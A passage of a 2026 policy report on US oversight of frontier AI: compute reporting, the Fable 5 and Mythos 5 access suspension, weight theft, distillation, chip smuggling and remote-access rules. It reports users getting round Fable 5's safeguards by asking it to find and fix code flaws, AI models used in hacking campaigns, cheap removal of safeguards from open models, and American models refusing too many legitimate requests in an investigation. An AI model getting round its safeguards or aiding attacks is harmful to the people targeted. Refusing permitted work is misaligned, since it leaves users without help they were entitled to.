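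But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and developers can refuse to work with it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that, days after Trump signed the June order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. Legislators outside the classified process may therefore struggle to judge how well the testing works.

The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 gives officials even less information. It provides for internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*; Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The team and the auditor report to the company's board committee. Each company works with its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, so results from two companies may not be comparable even if officials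 obtain them.

Private researchers can estimate a lot about AI compute from the outside. Epoch AI ranks the largest AI data centres by power capacity. Satellite images show a site's construction progress and cooling equipment, and chipmakers' sales figures give a rough upper limit on how many chips exist. These estimates are useful for checking a register of clusters, and they weaken the argument that officials know nothing about where compute is. But they don't show when a developer plans to start a training run.

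| Source | What officials can learn | When | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS's 2024 proposal | Who plans a large run or acquires a large cluster, plus answers to follow-up questions | Up to six months before a run | Developers below both triggers |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber abilities of a covered model | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it | Open models, companies that decline, and dangers outside cyber |
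| CAISI agreements | Results of direct tests | Before and after release | Companies without an agreement |
| White House accord | Only what companies choose to share | No fixed time | Most findings, which go to company boards |
| Satellite images and sales figures | Approximate size and location of large sites | During construction and use | What the chips are doing |

Compute reporting would mainly give officials more time. Suppose the developer that notified BIS on 15 April of an August run has 20,000 H100 chips, so the run takes 145 days. If it starts on 1 August, it finishes in late December, more than eight months after the notice. Under the June order, officials would have the model for at most 30 days before its release to other partners, probably in the following year.

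Testers couldn't test the model in April because it wouldn't exist yet, but they could arrange staff and secure computers, agree a testing date with the developer, and find out where the training would take place. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump also told defence, energy and intelligence officials after his order to help companies secure their data centres. A list of large sites would help those officials.

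The extra months matter most for a model that is good at hacking. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers in April 2026. Software makers need time to fix that many flaws before an attacker gets a similar model. The June order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs, and it could plan better if it knew when several more such models were likely to arrive. The agencies would need enough staff to use the notice.

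### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to the five senators' letter, the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

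The department acted after Amazon warned the government that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen it find a few minor flaws that were already known, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were equally capable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the government did not publish its reasons at the time.

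Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified a 2018 export-control law as the directive's likely legal basis. The law allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular export needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never on this scale. According to S&P Global (2026), Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing that the department did not need to consult other agencies before sending one.

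Notice of training runs would have made little difference. Officials already knew that Anthropic had built the models, and by Anthropic's account the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A notice filed before training also can't describe a weakness that someone finds after release.

Knowing how Fable 5 compared with its competitors would have been more useful. If GPT-5.5 already gave users everything the technique got out of Fable 5, restricting only Anthropic made little sense. To check this, officials needed recent results from the same tests on several companies' models, which CAISI could produce under its agreements. BIS's 2024 questions about red-team results would have helped too, though companies' own tests are harder to compare. A bill that required only notice of training runs and clusters would not provide this information.

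The eventual settlement suggests a narrower step was possible from the start. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a program that detects and blocks suspect requests, and said it stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company also said that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Kessler had told the House that the department relies on CAISI for such assessments, but it is unclear what CAISI advised before 12 June, or whether anyone asked.

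Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. GovCon Wire reported that Anthropic also promised the government wider access before release and faster notice of significant ways around its safeguards. These promises cover much of what officials lacked in June, but they bind only Anthropic.

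Even with better information, officials would have had few legal options. Just Security concluded that without broader safety rules, the department may be limited to one-off private directives. But with several months' notice, Anthropic and the department could have agreed how to share evidence of a weakness and how to restrict some users without cutting off the rest. They could have done this under the existing testing agreement, so the case for requiring early contact is stronger for developers without one.

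The episode prompted some security-minded Democrats to ask for a law, but they did not ask for compute reporting. On 3 August 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent six senior officials nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They asked what standards and legal powers the administration uses to restrict a model, who decides, and how a company can appeal. They also asked how officials distinguish an isolated weakness from an unacceptable danger, and how they treat companies with comparable models consistently.

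In their letter, the senators based their case on competition with China. They warned that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that the share price of a blacklisted Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the June suspension. They added that the company OpenAI's models attacked in July had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because American models refused too many of the requests. They called for a public framework in law, but did not ask companies to give notice of training runs or clusters.

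At the House hearing in July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. He was relying on the threat of another letter, which works only if officials know the model exists. A reporting duty would help them find out, but Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

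## Detecting and preventing theft of model weights

Export controls on chips lose much of their value if China can copy the models trained on those chips. Feith (2026) argued in *AI and the American Dream* that the American lead in compute will last only if policy preserves it. A thief who copies a finished model's weights gets around that lead because he doesn't have to pay for the training. Supporters of compute reporting therefore tell China hawks that a government that restricts chip exports should also find out how well developers protect their models. A hawk can accept this argument without believing that AI is dangerous in American hands.

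The argument gets stronger as chip controls get tighter. Mahmood (2026) told the House China committee in April that weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors push China towards illegitimate methods. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration. If he is right, each new chip control gives Chinese companies and spies another reason to try to steal the weights.

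### What a thief would gain

Take a model with a trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, and assume that the developer stores each one in a single byte. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries a billion bits per second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or a little over two hours.

The training run behind such a file could have used 20,000 H100 chips for five months. Running one copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the file, and 16 H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have enough. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to the House Select Committee on China, which describes Huawei's leading chip as comparable to the H100. China therefore has plenty of hardware to run a stolen model for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. Chip controls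 would still limit its commercial use of the model, because it would struggle to serve hundreds of millions of customers.

A stolen model also goes out of date, and its weights don't contain the developer's knowledge of how to build the next one. But whoever has the weights can train them further and remove the safeguards. In a joint report with the China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the cost of removing the safeguards from one openly published Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

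### What developers could report about their weights

Officials could ask a developer where it keeps its weights, who can access them, and how they are protected. They could also require a breach notice, a prompt report that someone has taken the weights or tried to. Officials would learn of a theft only from the breach notice, because an undetected theft would not change a list of sites and protections.

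The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal included questions about model weights, but it did not require notice of a theft. Its quarterly timetable would also have been far too slow for such notice.

A company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, so breach notices depend on the developer's own monitoring. An intruder who logs in with an employee's password and copies the weights slowly may look like an employee doing ordinary work. American intelligence agencies might discover the theft first, for example by finding the model on a foreign network. A list of who holds which weights would then help them work out whose model it was and whom to call.

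Counts of chips or operations don't help detect the theft of model weights, so a compute-reporting bill would catch it only if the bill also required breach notices. Copying a file takes almost no computation, so the theft wouldn't change the developer's next compute report. The stolen copy would run on the thief's chips, which are probably abroad and outside any domestic reporting duty. Even a thief who ran the model inside the United States would need only about 16 chips, far below the roughly 100,000 that would have triggered reporting for a cluster under BIS's proposal.

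### What an inventory is good for

Information about sites, access and protections can still help prevent a theft, most directly by helping officials set a security baseline that every frontier developer must meet. For example, if a developer limits the outbound connection from the machines that hold its weights to 10 million bits per second, copying the one-terabyte file takes more than nine days instead of two hours, which gives the security team much longer to notice. If officials learned that only some developers had such a limit, they could require it of all of them.

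Much of a security baseline would consist of more ordinary measures. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission on China that most major past intrusions came from lapses such as default passwords, unencrypted data and missing multi-factor authentication. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, added that many AI companies are young and have little experience of sophisticated espionage.

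The best-known scale for a baseline dates from May 2024, when Nevo, Lahav and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* at RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should probably stop:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets.
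- Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.
- Level 4 should stop the standard operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 should stop the operations to which those states give top priority.

According to RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights", reaching the highest of its five security levels would probably take years of work and help from government. Levels 4 and 5 are the relevant ones for China hawks because they are meant to protect against the most capable state hackers.

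Because each level is defined by the attackers it can stop, a company has to keep improving its defences to stay at the same one. Lohn described a Chinese operation that chained together about twenty AI models, built on Anthropic's technology, to attack real targets. The tools were ordinary, but the AI could keep trying different approaches. If a company relies on several imperfect layers of defence, a persistent attacker may find a weakness in each one. Lohn still called the boost to China's ability to break into systems more hypothetical than realised. At the April hearing, Mahmood said the United States could not protect its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them, according to House Select Committee on China Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*. In RAND's terms, he was saying that no American developer had reached level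 5.

An inventory would also help the FBI and the NSA decide where to send their people. They can't watch every AI company, and a model that is very good at hacking deserves more protection than a customer-service chatbot. If they knew which contractors and cloud providers had access to the weights of the most capable models, they could warn those companies first when they learned of a Chinese operation. The agencies would need enough staff to do this, and Lohn described CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency, as short-staffed after layoffs.

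Compute reporting could also help officials identify the sites that matter most for protecting model weights. Developers copy a model's weights to the data centres that run it for users, and every copy is another target for theft. A register of large clusters would show many of these sites, but it would miss a backup store or a small test laboratory with a complete copy. To find those, officials would have to ask where the weights are kept.

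Compute figures have a modest use here in deciding which companies must answer questions about their security. Lohn pointed to California's SB-53, an AI safety law that identifies covered developers partly by compute spending and partly by revenue of at least $500 million. Both tests identify companies that can afford serious security.

The inventory would itself be worth stealing, and the federal government has had sensitive data stolen before, including its own personnel records, which appear in Lohn's history of data theft. Officials could reduce the risk by keeping only sites and contacts in a central file and reading the security details at the developer's premises.

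### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The clearest documented theft of AI secrets for a Chinese company is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. The House Select Committee on China called it the first American conviction for economic espionage related to AI. According to the committee, Ding took more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputing infrastructure while secretly serving as chief technology officer of an AI start-up in China. As far as the public account shows, the theft did not involve model weights.

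The case shows that an insider can take valuable material from one of the world's most experienced technology companies. It also shows the limits of an inventory, because a government list of employees with access to those designs might well have included Ding, and his name on it would have aroused no suspicion. To catch someone like him, a company has to notice unusual copying or an undeclared second job.

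The public evidence in 2026 on the theft of weights is mostly about motive and opportunity. Lohn said China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing as leading models became useful for hacking. Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from general release, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Google's threat-intelligence group reported in September that hackers were increasingly targeting AI assets and listed weights among the valuable targets, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

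Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said after the November election that it seemed "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American companies. He offered no evidence, so his claim should be treated as speculation. The China committee had good reason to publicise such a theft in its April report, but its main findings concern chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and distillation. No public source appears to document China stealing the weights of a current frontier model.

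That absence is weak evidence of safety. A company may not have noticed a theft, or may have kept quiet about it, and the agencies may know things they can't publish. The joint House report of November 2026 has a classified annex. A duty to report breaches would at least make silence more informative, because a company that had discovered a theft could no longer legally hide it from the government.

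### Copying a model through its answers

The copying that companies and officials have documented is distillation, which requires only the original model's answers. Those answers are sold to the public, so the copier doesn't need to break into anything.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). OpenAI told the China committee the same month that most of the hostile distillation it saw appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia, but the committee's report gives no total from OpenAI. Google described a sharp rise in attempts to distill its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, though not all of the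 attempts were Chinese.

These numbers come from competitors of the accused companies, and they measure how much was copied, not how much the copying helped. The NSA, CISA and the FBI have since backed the accusation, naming six Chinese companies in a joint advisory in September. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. CNN quoted the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. China's embassy rejected the accusation as an attack on the country's progress.

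An inventory of weights would show nothing unusual during such a campaign, because the weights never leave the developer's machines. Compute reports would miss it too. As a rough estimate, assume that each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges ran to 2,000 tokens and that the model used 200 billion parameters for each token. A model performs about two operations per parameter per token, so the total is

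2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 2,000 × (1.6 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10²² operations.

That is less than one seven-thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations that would have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal. Even a figure a hundred times higher would be only about 1% of that threshold. The proposal also did not count operations used to answer users' questions. The copier does train a model afterwards, but an American reporting requirement would not cover a training run in China.

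The useful evidence is in the developer's customer records. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account may look normal. The three agencies told companies to look for accounts that run continuously, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, and accounts that act together. They also recommended stronger identity checks.

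Resellers make identity checks difficult. The China committee described resellers that route requests through many accounts and hide who sent them. One wholesaler, Chatfire, supplied more than 70 smaller operators and handled over $1 million of model use a day. If a developer closes one reseller's accounts, the same customer may return through another reseller or switch to a competing developer that hasn't yet noticed the pattern.

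Distillation competes with weight theft for hawks' attention, partly because a specific company has been accused of it. In *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, Johnson (2026) reported in July that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of covertly copying Fable to build Kimi K3. Many legislators mean this kind of copying when they talk about model theft, but a compute report addresses a different problem.

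### What Congress has proposed

The main bill is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April with John Moolenaar as a cosponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. FDD Action (2026) endorsed it, arguing that distillation lets China get round chip controls. Hawks worry about weight theft for the same reason.

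As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract abilities from closed American models, and the resellers who help them. The department would publish a list of attackers. A committee of agencies would then vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, and the president could freeze their American property.

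Despite its title, the introduced bill may not cover a hacker who breaks in and copies the weights. Its opening statement of Congress's views mentions weights, but its definition of a "model extraction attack" depends on "querying" the model, and a hacker can copy the file without doing that. The definition may also be too wide for distillation, because it covers querying that breaks a developer's terms of service. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) criticised the bill for relying so heavily on those terms, but accepted that existing laws are probably not enough against state-linked copying on this scale.

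The bill does not require American developers to report anything. They could choose whether to take part in the government's assessment and could "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially" tell the Commerce Department about attacks. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Lau and colleagues did not include it among the chip bills they named on 1 December as candidates for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

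The House Select Committee on China published *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026) the day after Huizenga introduced his bill. The committee asked Congress to treat hostile distillation as industrial espionage and to have BIS consider blacklisting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also asked Congress to authorise and fund an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center in the Department of Homeland Security, an idea from Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

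If OpenAI blocked a group of accounts and shared their payment details and traffic patterns through such a centre, Anthropic and Google could check whether the same group was using their models. The three companies had already begun to exchange such information by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A centre could also pass on warnings about attempts to steal weights, but companies have much less reason to admit that their own defences failed than to share evidence against a Chinese competitor. A voluntary centre would therefore probably receive more reports of distillation than of stolen weights.

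On 22 October, Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced a later bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with companies on standards for detecting and preventing distillation, but these too would be voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

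Hawks are willing to burden American companies in other areas of China policy. The China committee's April report recommends requiring chief executives who apply for high-risk export licences to certify personally that the application is accurate and the company has checked for diversion. Executives who knowingly or recklessly make false certifications could face criminal penalties. The committee later joined the Homeland Security Committee in asking Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere for documents as part of its inquiry into Chinese models. But the April report doesn't ask developers to certify that their weights are secure, or even to report thefts. The committee treats exporters as possible accomplices and developers as victims, though a developer with poor security can help China as much as a careless exporter can.

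On 30 April, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked whether the companies could stop Chinese agents from stealing their models, how they managed insider threats, and whether they had policies to notify the government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). An inventory and a breach-notice rule would cover the same questions, but a letter can't compel companies to answer. Apart from the AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers weight theft, the bills in this debate do little to require answers.

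Basic reporting and security rules may not require a new statute. Lohn suggested that CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, and perhaps to adopt security measures, as the Transportation Security Administration has done for pipelines and railways under both Biden and Trump. He also proposed that Congress could withhold the help developers want with energy, data centres and regulatory relief until they show that they can protect what they build.

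## Detecting smuggled chips and rented compute

A Chinese developer that can get American chips has less need to steal an American model. Companies barred from buying the chips mostly get access to them through smuggling or by renting them abroad. Supporters of compute reporting tell China hawks that better records in the United States would help expose both practices. Whether the records would help expose smuggling depends almost entirely on what they cover, because smugglers usually deal in far smaller quantities than the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have captured.

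### How investigators found Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces it to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, which set up the Singapore business in 2023. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that Megaspeed then bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba. American officials suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China. The company denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors have not charged it.

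Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments about the investigation. Commerce's monitoring systems detected suspicious activity in 2024. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive.

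With a list of Nvidia's sales, investigators would not have had to ask for these records. But they had the records and had visited the company by mid-2025, and Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its export blacklist until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. Citing The New York Times, Lau and colleagues write that Commerce handed the case to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, said the department still had to explain the delay, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. From what is public, slow decisions did more harm than missing data, and a new register would not have sped them up.

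### How big a smuggled consignment is

Other cases begin inside the American supply chain. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One was a co-founder of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In a November 2025 indictment, prosecutors accused three Chinese nationals of sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The two departments count 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration.

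Accounts of these cases tend to give values in dollars, so the number of chips has to be estimated. Assume that an H100 costs $40,000 including its share of the server. A billion dollars then buys

10⁹ ÷ 40,000 = 25,000 chips.

The office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The table compares these amounts with the trigger in the 2024 proposal, which is equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips in one cluster.

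| Purchase | Value | Estimated chips | Share of the cluster trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consignment of 2,000 chips | $80 million | 2,000 | 2% |
| A $100 million smuggling deal | $100 million | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| Each billion dollars in the March 2026 case | $1 billion | 25,000 | 25% |
| All of Megaspeed's reported purchases | $4.6 billion | 115,000 | 115% |

These figures are rough because newer chips cost more and run faster. They still show that a typical large smuggling deal is far too small to appear in a register of very large clusters.

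If 2,500 chips run for a year at 40% of their maximum speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A smuggler can therefore supply enough hardware for a serious training run at a fortieth of the American reporting threshold.

Megaspeed's purchases nominally exceed the 2024 rule's reporting threshold, but the rule would still have missed them because Megaspeed is a foreign company and may have spread its chips over several sites.

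Suppose instead that an American company owned a reportable cluster of 115,000 chips and secretly sold 2,000 of them. It would still own 113,000, and the proposal did not require owners to report disposals. Officials would learn the chips were gone only if they asked for an exact count and checked it.

### What a register of sales could show

A register of individual chips would suit the problem much better if every owner had to report when a chip was resold, moved or destroyed.

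Suppose a trading company in Texas buys 2,000 H100s and reports that it still has them. Running them would take about 2.8 megawatts, including cooling. If the company has no data centre and no contract for that much power, officials have a good reason to visit. If the company says it has sold the chips, it must name the buyer, who is also required to file a matching record. A smuggler can lie at each step, but an inspector can check each claim.

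The drawback is that far more companies would have to report than the maximum of 15 that BIS expected in 2024. A chip register would also cover distributors, server builders, cloud companies, universities and start-ups with a few machines. Congress could exempt anyone who owns fewer than 500 chips, but a smuggler could then split an order for 2,000 among five shell companies that buy 400 each.

A narrower version would require only chip makers and large server builders to report their sales. Few companies would have to file, and they already know who their direct customers are. Officials could not track the chips after the first resale, when diversion often happens, but they could see when several new companies with the same owner or address had placed similar orders.

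BIS would need people to follow up these leads. In August 2026, Senators Jon Husted (R-Ohio) and Mark Warner (D-Virginia) introduced four bills on China and technology. One would let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Another would double the time limit for export-control cases to ten years, because smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute.

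### Why Congress chose to follow chips abroad

The main smuggling bill, the Chip Security Act, applies to exported AI chips. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require these chips to carry a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted them. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion. John Moolenaar said the bill would protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power, according to Asianet Newsable.

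ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) explains that the bill lets companies count existing security practices as the required security mechanism and does not force them to install location tracking or a remote off switch. The commerce secretary could also waive some of the requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. These concessions probably made the 42–0 committee vote easier. The article calls the Supermicro indictment, which came days before the vote, the decisive trigger.

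Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists pings, inspections and companies' own attestations as ways to verify a chip's location. In one kind of ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster says representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. Rehman points out that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, so a smuggler may have time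 to move chips before the inspectors arrive.

The bill's duty to secure chips applies to exports, which leaves a gap. A smuggler can buy chips from an American reseller, describe the purchase as domestic, and ship them out without declaring what they are, so these chips may leave without a security mechanism. Chip makers could close the gap by putting the mechanism in every chip, but the bill does not appear to require that. A register of domestic sales would at least show the last known holder of the chips. This is the strongest link between smuggling and domestic reporting, and it concerns hardware sales rather than training runs.

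Two other bills come closer to the domestic market without creating a register. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which Rounds sponsored with Warner. It would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. A tip from a warehouse worker who notices false labels could be more useful than a quarterly form, and honest companies would have nothing to file.

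Another bill in the Husted–Warner package, the ADVERSARIES Act, would have BIS review whether blacklisted companies' US affiliates can obtain controlled products that their foreign parents can't. The senators have therefore recognised that a purchase inside the country can be a security problem, but they don't ask buyers to report.

In early December, while the Chip Security Act was still pending, Elizabeth Warren summed up its purpose by saying that any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged, Eastland reported.

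### Renting chips instead of buying them

Companies can rent advanced chips instead of smuggling them. In October 2023, BIS barred exports of these chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips that would be rented to such an entity. BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts how, after the 2023 rule, demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

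To address part of the problem, the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models. The rule would have applied to data centres inside the United States and targeted foreign customers rather than American developers, which makes it the version of compute reporting best suited to China hawks.

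The department does not appear to have finished the proposed rules. In December 2024 officials were still considering an update to them, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024). Trump took office the next month and revoked the Biden order that had called for reports on foreign training runs.

Congress returned to the question with the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, which the House passed 369–22 on 12 January 2026. The act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips much as it regulates exports, with licences and penalties, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Two Republicans, Dave McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, back the Senate version. The Senate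 had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

The bill could apply to chips inside the United States. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes it as an attempt to bring some foreign use of American-hosted compute under export controls, and says cloud providers will probably need to check customers more strictly. But the bill mainly authorizes BIS to impose such controls, so its effect on domestic cloud providers would depend on the rules BIS wrote. A large majority for the bill shows that members accept regulation of foreign customers, but they might still oppose a duty to report every large training run in an American data centre.

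### The interim rule of November 2026

BIS acted before the Senate did, releasing an interim rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual attribution as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

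The rule's main threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 scores about 16,000 (1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits), so the threshold works out at

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives the figure of 750 H100s, citing TechCrunch. That is less than 1% of the 2024 reporting threshold for clusters. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations that would have made a training run reportable. BIS is willing to intervene far below these thresholds when the customer is Chinese.

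Suppose an exporter wants to ship 5,000 H100s to a data centre in Japan. The exporter must find out whether Chinese companies, or customers that they own or control, will use the site. It needs a licence if they will use 1,000 of the chips, but this part of the rule doesn't require one if they will use only 500. If the data centre later lets them use 1,000 chips instead of 500, its operator needs permission even though the chips haven't moved. Operators that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

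Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the count includes data centres networked to work as one. Operators therefore can't avoid it by splitting a linked system into small sites. A Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. It would have difficulty doing a single large training run on them, but could use them to answer customers' questions or run many smaller experiments.

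Companies hold most of the information about who rents compute. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Officials see these records when somebody applies for a licence or when they investigate, but they don't receive regular reports on who rents what.

The monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned companies in Malaysia and four other countries are an exception. The supplier files them, according to WilmerHale, but they describe an American customer's purchases. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia will also make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

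The rule may not fully survive a legal challenge. BIS had called for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to control rented compute. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the rule. BIS also now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which surprised companies that had relied on its earlier advice. Passing the Remote Access Security Act would give the controls a firmer legal basis. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would go further and permanently ban Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues.

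The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to "overseas data centers", and the licence requirement depends on a chip's export or its transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 chips in Virginia does not appear to trigger that requirement.

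### What a cloud provider already knows

American cloud providers could report such a customer without reading its data or code. They bill by type of chip and length of use, so they can calculate the most computation a customer could have done. If a customer rents 8,000 H100s for 90 days, the upper limit is

8,000 × 10¹⁵ × (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

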